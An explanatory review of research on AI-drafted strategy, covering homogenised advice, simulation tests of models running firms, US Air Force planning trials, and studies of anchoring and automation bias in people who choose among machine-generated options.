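Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to recent management writing, in which "augmentation" and "differentiation" have favourable associations and "commoditisation" does not. They coined "trendslop" for advice that follows such fashions instead of fitting the situation.

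A steady preference is not always a mistake. Long-term planning is reasonable for most firms most of the time, and human consultants who read the same business press may also favour it. The preference becomes a problem when the advice stays the same despite a change in circumstances, as when a ferry company three months from running out of cash gets a ten-year plan. The simulations show that the answers changed little with the context, but not how often the advice was wrong, because strategic choices like these rarely have an agreed right answer. A forced choice between two loaded words is also a harsher test than drafting a plan from a full set of accounts, where the figures might influence the advice more.

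The researchers still recommend using models to generate alternatives, risks and other people's points of view. To offset the leanings, they suggest asking explicitly for strong arguments for the unfashionable side. The ferry board could ask for the best case for a basic service at the lowest fare, even if it expects to reject that option.

### Variety across firms

Firms may get the same list of options even when the options on that list differ widely. For example, a prompt that gives one ferry board four very different options could give its rivals the same four.

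Deng and colleagues found that, with Gemini, the title-first method made each list more varied but made the first ideas of different sessions more alike than the plain request did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it increased variety both within each list and among the first ideas of different sessions. A firm therefore can't assume that a prompt that makes its own list more varied will also make its ideas differ from competitors'.

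Firms send different briefs, which should make the answers more varied, but the evidence on how much is mixed. A one-line persona was enough to change which fitness products a model proposed, yet long company descriptions barely changed the kinds of strategy a model tended to recommend. These findings are compatible. If a model advised a ferry company to offer sunset cruises and a bakery to offer sourdough classes, Deng and colleagues would label those as different ideas, while Romasanta and colleagues would count both as differentiation.

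There is little direct evidence from firms. International Business Times UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* goes beyond the research it describes, which tested models on scenarios and did not follow chief executives. Digiday's *Marketing strategists search for a solution to AI's all-too predictable outputs* reports complaints from advertising strategists about a "sameness trap". One of them, Zoe Scaman, made her own version of the persona method, a tool built on the published writings of the science-fiction author Ursula K. Le Guin, to push her own work in unusual directions. These complaints show that some professionals notice the similarity, but not how common it is or whether their clients' campaigns have become more alike.

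Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers that linked the use of AI tools to higher individual productivity and a narrower range of topics across science. Scientists choose their tools and topics for many reasons, so the tools may not have caused all of the narrowing. Companies also have stronger reasons than scientists to avoid doing what their rivals do. Similar lists of AI-drafted options would lead to similar strategies only if boards also chose the same options and were able to carry them out.

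### When people and models work together

In practice people add their own ideas to a model's, and experiments disagree about whether the mixture is more varied or less. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East brings together four studies that mostly point to less variety. In one, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write eight-sentence stories and offered some of them up to five story openings from a model. Evaluators rated the assisted stories as more novel, especially those by less creative writers, but they were also more alike. In the study of waste materials, a person working with a model often beat a human crowd on overall quality, but the crowd produced most of the unusual ideas.

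A third study, modelled on the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, compared using AI to write captions with using it to select them. Captions became more alike when a model helped to write them, but variety stayed close to the level of people working without AI when the model only helped to select among captions that people had written. The researchers traced the loss of variety to drafting, the step that organisations hand over when they ask a model for options.

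Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite effect on variety. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries each saw a set of example ideas before proposing creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Some sets came entirely from earlier participants, and others included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT. The new answers became examples for later participants in the same condition, so the researchers could track how each collection of ideas developed.

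When participants saw many AI examples, their ideas varied more, and this variety grew faster. Seeing only a few AI examples had no such effect. Seeing many did not make individual ideas more original, as scored by a program whose ratings correlated at 0.81 with human judgements.

The comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement. Doshi and Hauser compared people who had a model's openings with people who had none. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw a model's ideas with people who saw other people's ideas and could have been copying one another. The model's ideas came from outside the group, so they may have reduced that copying. Participants in this second study also saw the AI ideas only in passing, without asking for them or working on them with the model.

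Both results come from small creative tasks, and Ashkinaze and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Both also rely on automatic measures of similarity, which can reflect style rather than substance, although Deng and colleagues found that such measures mostly exaggerate gaps without reversing them. For AI-drafted plans, the case that AI reduces variety is stronger, because a board that asks a model for its options is more like the writers who received openings than the volunteers who happened to see a few AI ideas. However, if the ferry company's directors discuss the same three ideas at every meeting, a model's list could widen their discussion while making the company's options more like those of other operators.

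## How good are plans drafted by AI?

Researchers have measured the quality of AI-drafted plans by asking judges to score them, by running a model's decisions through a business simulation, and by having experts check whether each plan would work. A plan can do well on one measure and badly on another, so no single score covers all three. For example, a proposal to charter second-hand ferries might score well with investors but lose money in a simulated market, or make money in the simulation but depend on a ship that is too long for one of the piers on its route.

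### What investors thought of AI-written business plans

In early 2024, Csaszar and colleagues compared entrepreneurs' business plans with plans written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They used ten applications to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem the business would solve, and it wrote its own solution, account of the market and plan for reaching customers. They also used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' versions, so that writing mistakes would not decide the result.

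250 people with investing experience each read one version of each of the ten plans, without knowing who or what had written it. On average, they scored the model's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' plans. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and 0.14 is a small difference. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen plan by the model would score higher than a randomly chosen plan by an entrepreneur about 54 per cent of the time.

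The advantage came from businesses that the accelerator had turned down, for which the model's version scored 0.29 standard deviations above the entrepreneur's. The two versions scored about the same for accepted businesses. An organisation with a weak planner may therefore gain more from a model's draft than one with a good planner.

Ten businesses is a small sample, and the evaluators stated their interest in investing but did not have to put in any money. The model also started from the entrepreneurs' statement of the problem, so it did not have to frame the problem itself.

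Plans drafted with AI can be rated highly and still be wrong. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reviews two experiments in which employees worked with GPT-4. At Procter & Gamble, 776 professionals worked on product innovation challenges with or without the model, and independent experts rated the AI-assisted solutions 0.37 standard deviations higher. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the model improved work on a range of tasks. But on one business case that required making sense of messy information about a particular firm, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, even though their write-ups were rated higher for quality.

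According to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), Prothit Sen and colleagues found that language models outperformed people at finding possible analogies for a strategic problem, but not at matching them to the problem. A model might quickly suggest that a ferry operator copy what an airline did with its rural routes, but someone would still have to work out whether ferries and aeroplanes are similar enough for the comparison to hold.

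### Running a battery company for eight years

To compare GPT-3.5 with later models, Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. Companies sell access to 21 of the models, and the other 13 are open-source.

The player manages a fictional battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue, and a newer technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Every year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides up a research budget that cannot cover everything.

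Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition reduces sales of the established battery, and even good management cannot entirely prevent this. Supercapacitors earn little until several years of focused research take them past a technical threshold, after which demand can grow very quickly. Ignoring them leaves the player with a shrinking company, but spending too much on them too early leaves too little money for the established business, which has to pay for the research. The best results usually come from protecting the established battery while investing modestly in supercapacitors early on. The game ends early if the player loses money three years in a row or sells far less than forecast, because the company then fires its manager.

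Each model received the information that human players see and returned 14 numbers for the year and an explanation of its strategy. Back Bay Battery is widely used, so some models' training data probably included material about it. When the researchers asked six models how to win the game, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. They therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers and rewrote the briefing. None of the six models could give useful advice when asked about the game under its invented name.

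Allen and McDonald combined three outcomes into one score: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. To avoid counting the same money twice, they left the final year's supercapacitor revenue out of total revenue. They rescaled each outcome so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1:

rescaled outcome = (result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

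The composite score is the average of the three. The invented runs below show how a manager who concentrates on the established battery would score, and how one who invests in both would.

| Run | Profit | Revenue | Final-year supercapacitor revenue | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The cautious manager makes more profit but gets a much lower score. With these numbers, profit would need more than 70 per cent of the weight for the cautious run to score higher. Owners might give profit that much weight if they planned to sell the company in eight years, so the composite score includes a judgement about what a company is for.

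### Why the newer models did worse

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below the average of 249 MBA students who had played the game. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat that average. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The open-source models generally did much worse than the commercial ones.

The leading models from the second half of 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3) scored below both the earlier models and the student average. This was partly because they strongly tended to invest in the established business at the expense of the new one. GPT-5, for example, made a relatively high profit but earned little revenue from supercapacitors. In one explanation, it proposed stopping all research on them because of the long lead times and the poor fit with current market demand.

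That result is surprising because Romasanta and colleagues found that almost all models favoured the long term over the short term when asked to choose between them in words. A model's budgets may not match its stated preferences. A board should therefore check how a draft allocates money, since a plan can list preparing for the future as a goal but allocate only 2 per cent of the budget to it.

Allen and McDonald checked whether the game's rules had caused the drop. The newer models tended to get fired early, which cut their revenue, so the researchers reran the game in a mode where nobody gets fired. GPT-5 and o3 still did well on profit and badly on supercapacitors.

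The instructions were another possible cause. The original request asked for strategic decisions without naming a goal, and a model could reasonably have assumed that the goal was profit. When the researchers told the models to focus on the emerging technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but they still scored below what the best earlier models had achieved with the original request. The same instruction made o3-mini, the best model in the test, do much worse. It overspent on supercapacitors and was fired much sooner. A planning officer therefore cannot assume that a model picked from a ranking will do equally well with a different request.

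General ability did not reliably predict how well a model ran the battery company either. Up to o4-mini, models that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions also ran the company better. Among the newest models in the study, those with higher scores ran it worse.

The comparison with students is rough. They were in the second year of a selective US programme, and their course covered the dilemma at the centre of the game, which probably helped them. But they played unsupervised in their own time, and the researchers could not rule out that some recent students had used ChatGPT. Allen and McDonald therefore treat the students' scores as context and put more weight on the comparison between models.

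The simulation is also designed so that the supercapacitor can succeed if the player funds it properly, whereas real companies often back technologies that never sell. If the new product had been bound to fail, the models' caution would have looked sensible. The result is good evidence that these models were too cautious in this situation, but one simulation cannot show that they are too cautious in general.

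The researchers ran the study's newest models in December 2025. The benchmark's public page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes the same pattern of steady improvement followed by a recent decline. Neither the article nor the page shows how models released later in 2026 would perform. Performance has changed rapidly in both directions, which is a reason to test a current model before relying on it.

### A simulated car company

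An earlier experiment put GPT-4o in charge of a simulated car company. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes the game, which was based on real data about prices, car sales and economic disruption. Between February and July 2024, 344 people played it. They were students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Players had to increase the company's market value for as long as they could without a virtual board firing them.

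Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* reports that GPT-4o did better than the human players in a simulation on profit and market share but dealt badly with sudden shocks. After some early successes, it kept maximising short-term growth and was unprepared when the market changed. The executives made the same mistake, and the virtual board fired both them and the model sooner than the students, who had tried to stay adaptable.

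The researchers compared GPT-4o with only four people, not 344, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024). These were the two best students and two executives. With only two executives, their results could easily reflect bad luck. One of the researchers had also founded the firm that designed the game.

GPT-4o beat the student average in the battery simulation by balancing the short term against the long term. In the car simulation, it focused on the short term and was fired. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, and the games have different rules and goals, but the contrast is another reason not to generalise from one simulation.

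### The US Air Force trials

Military planners can ask the narrower question of whether a course of action would work at all. The US Air Force has tested software on this question in a series of short trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Teams from six companies and one Air Force unit built tools alongside the officers and airmen who would use them. The figures below come from the second and third trials, both held in Las Vegas in 2025.

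| Trial and measure | AI software | Military staff |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, plans produced | 10 in about 8 seconds | 3 in about 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, time taken | Under a minute | About 19 minutes |
| DASH-3, workable plans | 97% (best system) | 48% |

The task in DASH-2 was to match weapons and aircraft to targets. The software produced plans much faster than people did, but published figures for the difference vary. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times as fast. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, put the advantage at 16 times.

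Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. People would struggle to check them all. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need about five hours to check one system's solutions to a single problem.

The AI-drafted plans would need checking, because some of them would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team, gave The War Zone an example in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can stop the sensor from finding its target. Such an error is easy to miss because the weapon, the aircraft and the target could all look sensible in the written plan.

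The Air Force's own account was more positive. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. She adds that, in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, though the higher figure is an estimate. The two accounts are compatible because human plans also contain errors.

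### How much the 97 per cent figure means

DASH-3 set broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best system's plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", in the Air Force's phrase, compared with 48 per cent for people's plans. These results drew the most attention.

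This compares the best system with typical people. Even if all the systems were equally good, the top score would be partly luck. If seven systems each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a workable plan, and the judges checked 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 90 per cent. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but a fairer test would compare the average system with the average staff member, or the best system with the best staff member. It could also test the winning system again on new problems.

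Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports Ohlund's own caution that the people were also working under unusual conditions. The organisers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems, a one-hour limit and a lot of pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an airman with two years' training. The staff also had to use unclassified approximations of the data they normally relied on.

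Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best system had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance beforehand into a form its software could use. The system's 97 per cent therefore reflects careful human preparation as well as good software. An organisation that gave the same system untidy files might get a much worse result.

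The pressure was meant to be realistic, so the comparison may be fair for a headquarters that has to respond within minutes to an unfamiliar attack. It is much weaker evidence about a staff that has a week to plan and its usual information. At the ferry company, the closest equivalent would be the duty manager on a night when two ships break down at once, and the board's decision about the fleet would be a poor match.

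The Air Force also designed the trial, judged the plans and announced the results, and the team in charge was developing this kind of software. The figures may still be right, but they would be more convincing if outside judges had assessed the plans without knowing the source of each one. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether the software had overcome the problem with cloud that the general described.

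It is often unclear what kind of software produced the plans. Henley mentions the risk that language models will produce false output, and Ohlund said his team saw none, but the Air Force did not identify the companies involved. An optimisation program can match weapons to targets if someone has entered the right data and limits. A good score by such a program would not be evidence that a chatbot could write an equally reliable plan.

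If 97 per cent of plans are valid and failures are independent, a list of ten still has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one plan that would not work, so it needs checking. Validity is also a minimum standard, since a workable plan can still lose more lives or use more fuel than another. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH-3, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force could carry out.

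The Air Force has continued the trials in 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that a follow-on experiment led to faster decisions and better cooperation between people and machines. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later trial with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew, where officials stressed that good tools can remove mental workload. These findings are useful for understanding how people work with the software, but they do not replace a second measurement of how many plans would succeed.

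### Results in real firms

None of these studies tested whether a real company did better after adopting an AI-drafted strategy. The experiments at Procter & Gamble and Boston Consulting Group involved real employees, but the researchers measured the quality of their work rather than its effect on a business. The last outcome measured in the accelerator study was investors' interest.

Research on acquisitions comes closer to company decisions. Xinying Qu and colleagues used machine learning to predict how stock markets would react to acquisition announcements. According to the Academy of Management's summary, such predictions improved the selection of deals and targets. But predicting the market's reaction is a different task from drafting a strategy, and that reaction is investors' early guess about whether the deal will pay off.

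A direct test would randomly assign some firms to use AI-drafted options and others to plan as usual, then compare their results over several years. The firms would have to carry out their chosen plans, and some would abandon them or copy their competitors.

Such a trial would also need to be large. Suppose AI drafting raised profits by 0.14 standard deviations, the same small difference as in the investors' scores. Under the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 800 firms in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the true effect were half as large, they would need about four times as many.

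The ferry company could find out much sooner whether the duty manager or the model makes better weekly schedules if it tossed a coin each Monday to choose between them and compared the number of late sailings. If the better method improved results by one standard deviation, about 16 weeks of each would give the same chance of detecting the difference. A smaller improvement would take longer to detect. The duty manager would have to leave the model's schedule alone unless it was unsafe, because correcting it every week would turn the trial into a test of the two working together.

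## Do people stay close to the options a machine shows them?

Suppose the ferry board reads the model's list of plans and chooses the two small ships, at roughly the price in the draft. The list could have influenced the directors in more than one way. People tend to call all of these anchoring or overreliance, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Three effects that look alike

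Anchoring, in the narrow sense, is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have seen. If the draft lists a small ship at 20 million, the finance director may estimate 22 million, even though she would have estimated 30 million from the shipyards' quotations alone. Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms. People may start from the number and stop adjusting too soon, or the number may remind them of facts that fit it, such as the cheapest ship they remember. Researchers can test for the effect by varying the number at random and checking whether the estimates move in the same direction.

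Fixation affects the search for options. La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, describe it as elaborating on existing suggestions instead of exploring new directions. A common explanation is that seeing an idea brings related ideas to mind and makes unrelated ones harder to recall. A director who has just read about two small ships will think of three small ships sooner than of a merger. If fixation occurs, people who have seen an idea will write options that resemble it more than those written by people who haven't.

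Automation bias occurs only when the source is a machine, and may arise from trust in the software or a wish to save effort. A researcher could test for it by giving directors the same plan and a surveyor's report, telling half that software wrote the plan and half that a junior planner did, and recording which facts they look up. If the directors who believe software wrote the plan open the report less often, that is automation bias, because neither anchoring nor fixation would predict the difference.

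### Thirty pilots and a route planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when a machine drafts a plan and a person chooses. The 30 pilots in the study came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to decide how an aircraft already in flight should respond to bad weather ahead. One screen showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. A second screen compared the fuel, distance and arrival time of up to four routes.

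The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the tool:

- Sketching: the pilot drew a route by clicking on points along it, and the computer filled in the fuel, the arrival times and recommended altitudes.
- Constraints: the pilot could also say how much turbulence and rain to allow, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- Automatic: the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, allowing no turbulence and no rain. The pilot could still change the limits or sketch a different route.

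Every pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

| Flight and choice | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook: flew the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet: went north, the better direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio: flew the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
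| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms, but six of those who sketched stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. They did so because drawing a route one leg at a time made them zoom in on the point where the aircraft could turn towards its destination. There they saw how close the next leg came to the storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on a map of the whole country and decided that it seemed fine.

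Both routes were reasonable, so nobody had made a mistake. But once the computer had made its suggestion, nothing prompted the pilots to ask whether the forecast might be wrong. The researchers admit that they missed the same point when they designed the case. They expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but did not foresee that this would matter on the first flight.

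### A poor route over Texas

The researchers chose the third flight because the program would handle it badly. Storms were scattered across the region, some of them too high to fly over, and the program treated the forecast as certain. It proposed an eastern route between two large, severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A western route was better, but the program offered it only to pilots who allowed light turbulence and light rain.

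Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted the eastern route, as did three with the constraints version and one with only the sketching tool. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The comparison is between four pilots and one, and Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. If the version of the tool had made no difference, a gap at least that wide between two groups of ten would still occur about 30 per cent of the time. The researchers would have needed about 32 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between acceptance rates of 10 and 40 per cent.

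The pilots' behaviour before choosing is more informative than the count. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those with the constraints version, a statistically significant difference. Several pilots with the automatic version produced the western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They had no third route in mind, so they went back to the computer's. They did not test the eastern route in a similar way by asking what the storms on either side of it might do. One later told the researchers that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

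Automation bias seems to fit this behaviour better than simple fixation, which would have led the pilots to search less. They examined the computer's route less critically than the alternative. However, no pilot received the same route from a human colleague, so the experiment cannot show whether it mattered that a machine had proposed it. People may be less critical of any plan that has already been proposed. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label, because it does not explain which facts a particular screen led the pilots to look at or ignore.

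Pilots who drew the route by hand sometimes chose poor ones too. The pilot who chose the eastern route without any suggestion picked whichever next point looked safest each time, and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another pilot's sketched path went all the way round the east of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

### Dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan and monitor flights from the ground, so their job is closer than a pilot's to that of the ferry company's duty manager. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers to find out when the computer's suggestions improved or worsened the dispatchers' planning, and how their thinking changed.

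Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) consider the dispatchers and the pilots together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They conclude that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can affect both how they assess the situation and how they evaluate other solutions. This weakens the usual safeguard against faulty software, which is to have a person make the final decision, because that person may have seen the software's answer while forming their own view of the problem. The counts of one, three and four who took the poor route cover only the pilots, so they don't show how often dispatchers would make the same choice.

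Aerospace America reports that when Alaska Airlines tried Flyways, an AI route-planning program, for six months from mid-2020, its dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions. That figure does not show whether they relied on the program too much or too little, because the same percentage could result from accepting exactly the good suggestions or from rejecting many good ones and accepting some bad ones.

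### When a model helps to frame the problem

The flight experiments had a clear problem, a storm in the way. A board often has to work out what its problem is before it looks for options. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a randomised trial with 305 MBA students that varied whether a language model helped with that step.

The model's help led the students to generate more alternatives. Those alternatives had less strategic focus when the model helped formulate the problem, but not when it helped only with thinking up and evaluating ideas.

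*LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024), a public registration of what seems to be the same trial, describes the planned procedure. The students would read a short case about a company with falling profits, identify the causes, list every strategic option they could see and mark the best one. A third would work without a model, a third would use one only for the options, and a third would use one for both the causes and the options.

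The registered measure closest to strategic focus is the number and share of options that are strategic rather than operational. Two coders would sort the options without knowing which group each student was in. For the ferry company, handing a route to a neighbouring operator would probably count as strategic, while changing the cleaning rota would count as operational.

Focus could mean the number of strategic options or their share of the list, and the difference matters. Suppose one student lists five options, four of them strategic, and a student with a model lists ten, five of them strategic. The share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, but the second student has one more strategic option. A board with the longer list would have more sorting to do but would not have lost anything. If the number of strategic options had also fallen, the model's help would have done damage.

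Kim and colleagues suggest that the model shaped how students understood the problem, and that this understanding then anchored their search. They call their approach abductive, meaning they looked for an explanation that would fit the results they already had. They did not mention anchoring when they registered their plans. The idea is plausible, but the trial that prompted it cannot also test it. The effect they propose is also closer to fixation than to the anchoring of an estimate, because a description of the problem holds the students back, rather than a number.

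A more ordinary possible explanation is that the students' options follow from the model's diagnosis. Asked why profits are falling, a model may list many causes, most of them operational, and the students may then write a remedy for each. A new experiment could test this by giving one group a diagnosis that blames the company's market position and another group one that blames its running costs. If the first group then proposed mostly strategic options and the second mostly operational ones, the diagnosis would be shaping which options people look for. Boards would then need a better diagnosis, but they would not need to keep models away from the problem altogether.

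*Discovering Alternative Strategies*, also from INSEAD, reports four randomised experiments in which outside help broadened the strategic alternatives that people considered. The participants were 1,033 MBA students and executives and 1,000 managers. Some received frameworks that set out the main dimensions of a choice and helped them combine these into mutually exclusive alternatives. A framework for the ferry board might list the questions of which islands to serve, how often, and with whose ships, and leave the directors to answer them. A model's diagnosis already contains the answers, which may be why it had a different effect, although the two studies did not compare them.

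### An AI peer in the group

La Scala and colleagues studied what happens when AI ideas arrive while people are still producing their own. The 96 participants, students at a Swiss university, worked in 23 groups on digital products for social and environmental problems. Each group had 15 minutes to post short, anonymous ideas on a shared screen. In some groups everyone saw each idea as soon as it was posted, and in others the ideas appeared between rounds. Two of the four conditions included an "AI peer", GPT-4o, which read the group's ideas and added its own, labelled as AI-generated.

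The AI peer's ideas scored 0.64 for originality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students' ideas scored 0.44. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the AI peer's presence affected the students' own ideas. The brackets give the range that has a 94 per cent probability of containing the true effect under the researchers' statistical model.

| Effect of the AI peer on students | Ideas shown live | Ideas shown between rounds |
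|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | −0.61 (−1.22 to −0.07) | 0.16 (−0.37 to 0.67) |
| Originality | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) | −0.24 (−0.51 to 0.01) |

Only the drop in the number of ideas during live sharing is clear. The drop in originality between rounds is small, and its uncertainty range just includes zero. The headline finding that the AI peer reduced both output and originality combines these two results, which come from different settings.

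The researchers suggest that new AI ideas interrupted the students during live sharing, a problem known as production blocking. For the rounds, they suggest social loafing, in which people try less hard because a capable teammate is doing the work. Neither explanation involves fixation, and the experiment was not set up to detect it, because the researchers did not measure how closely the students' ideas resembled the AI peer's. Students who copied the AI peer's highly original ideas might even have scored higher for originality.

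Each condition also had its own classroom, and students could talk within their groups, so a lively room or a talkative group could explain some of the difference. The analysis treated students as independent even though group members influenced one another, which probably makes the ranges too narrow. Still, students rated the experience, including its practical usefulness, more highly when the AI peer took part. An organisation that judged such a tool by asking staff whether they liked it would not notice that they were contributing less.

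### When staying close is the right choice

Following a computer's suggestion can be the right choice, so a study that measures only how often people do it can mistake good decisions for bad ones. Layton and colleagues found that the computer's suggestion helped on the second flight. The storm looked smaller to the south, and four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went that way. There were headwinds to the south, but three of those four had never looked at the winds. Going south took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Every pilot with the automatic version went north.

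Whether the automatic version is worth having depends on how often its suggestions are poor, and how much the mistakes cost. Take the second and third flights as typical of good and poor suggestions. When the suggestion is good, 40 per cent of the pilots who sketch choose badly and none of those with the automatic version do. When it is poor, the figures are 10 and 40 per cent. If f is the share of flights with a poor suggestion, the two versions produce equally many bad choices when

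0.4f = 0.1f + 0.4(1 − f)

which gives f = 0.57. The automatic version would produce fewer bad choices unless the computer were wrong on more than half of all flights. But flying between two severe storms is much worse than arriving eight minutes late. If it counts as ten times as bad, the break-even point falls to about 12 per cent, and if it counts as a hundred times as bad, to little more than 1 per cent. With ten pilots in each group these figures are very rough, but they show why a tool can improve most decisions and still be dangerous.

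An experiment can separate sensible trust from error only if it includes cases where the suggestion is poor and the chooser could have found that out. The third flight met this condition. Pilots with the automatic version were selective to some extent: nine took the computer's route on the first flight, but only four did on the third. However, the two flights also differed in difficulty, so the poor suggestion may not fully explain the drop.

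A better design would give all the pilots the same flight, storms and information, then randomly show half of them the eastern route and half the western route. If each group favoured the route it had seen, the suggestion would be influencing pilots regardless of its merits, and the researchers could count how many it had moved towards the worse route. Experiments that vary when people receive AI help can also compare their own first answers with their later ones.

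Even these designs need some agreement on which option is worse. Experienced pilots disagreed about the fourth flight, where going north saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, while going south kept the aircraft farther from a storm moving north-east. The INSEAD trial has the same difficulty, because a company whose real problem is high running costs may need operational remedies more than strategic ones. Kim and colleagues planned to collect ratings of the options' quality only if their budget allowed.

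A fleet decision has no agreed right answer either, but a fleet plan can contain a definite mistake, such as a ship too long for one of the piers. The ferry company could leave a mistake like this in a practice draft and see whether any director finds it. This would test how well the directors check a plan, though they could find the mistake and still never think of an option outside the list.

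## What reduces anchoring on the machine's options?

Researchers have tested three ways to reduce anchoring: writing your own options before seeing the model's, asking the model for questions instead of drafts, and committing to an answer before seeing its recommendation. But they often measured how closely people's ideas resembled the model's, which does not show whether a method helps people reject poor suggestions without also rejecting good ones.

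### Writing options first

The simplest remedy is to delay access to the model. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people recruited online to think of points supporting a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas before the software unlocked it.

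People who started alone had ideas that overlapped less with the model's (0.65 compared with 0.90 on the researchers' measure). They also listed more ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They rated their sense of ownership of the ideas higher, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 4.0. Each person's ideas were about equally varied in both groups. The delay added a little over two minutes to a task that otherwise took under ten.

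Part of the drop in overlap follows from the procedure, because people who must write three ideas without the model will usually submit some of their own. The experiment does not show that they judged the model's ideas more critically. The lower overlap may still be enough for a board mainly worried that the model's list will crowd out options the directors would otherwise have proposed.

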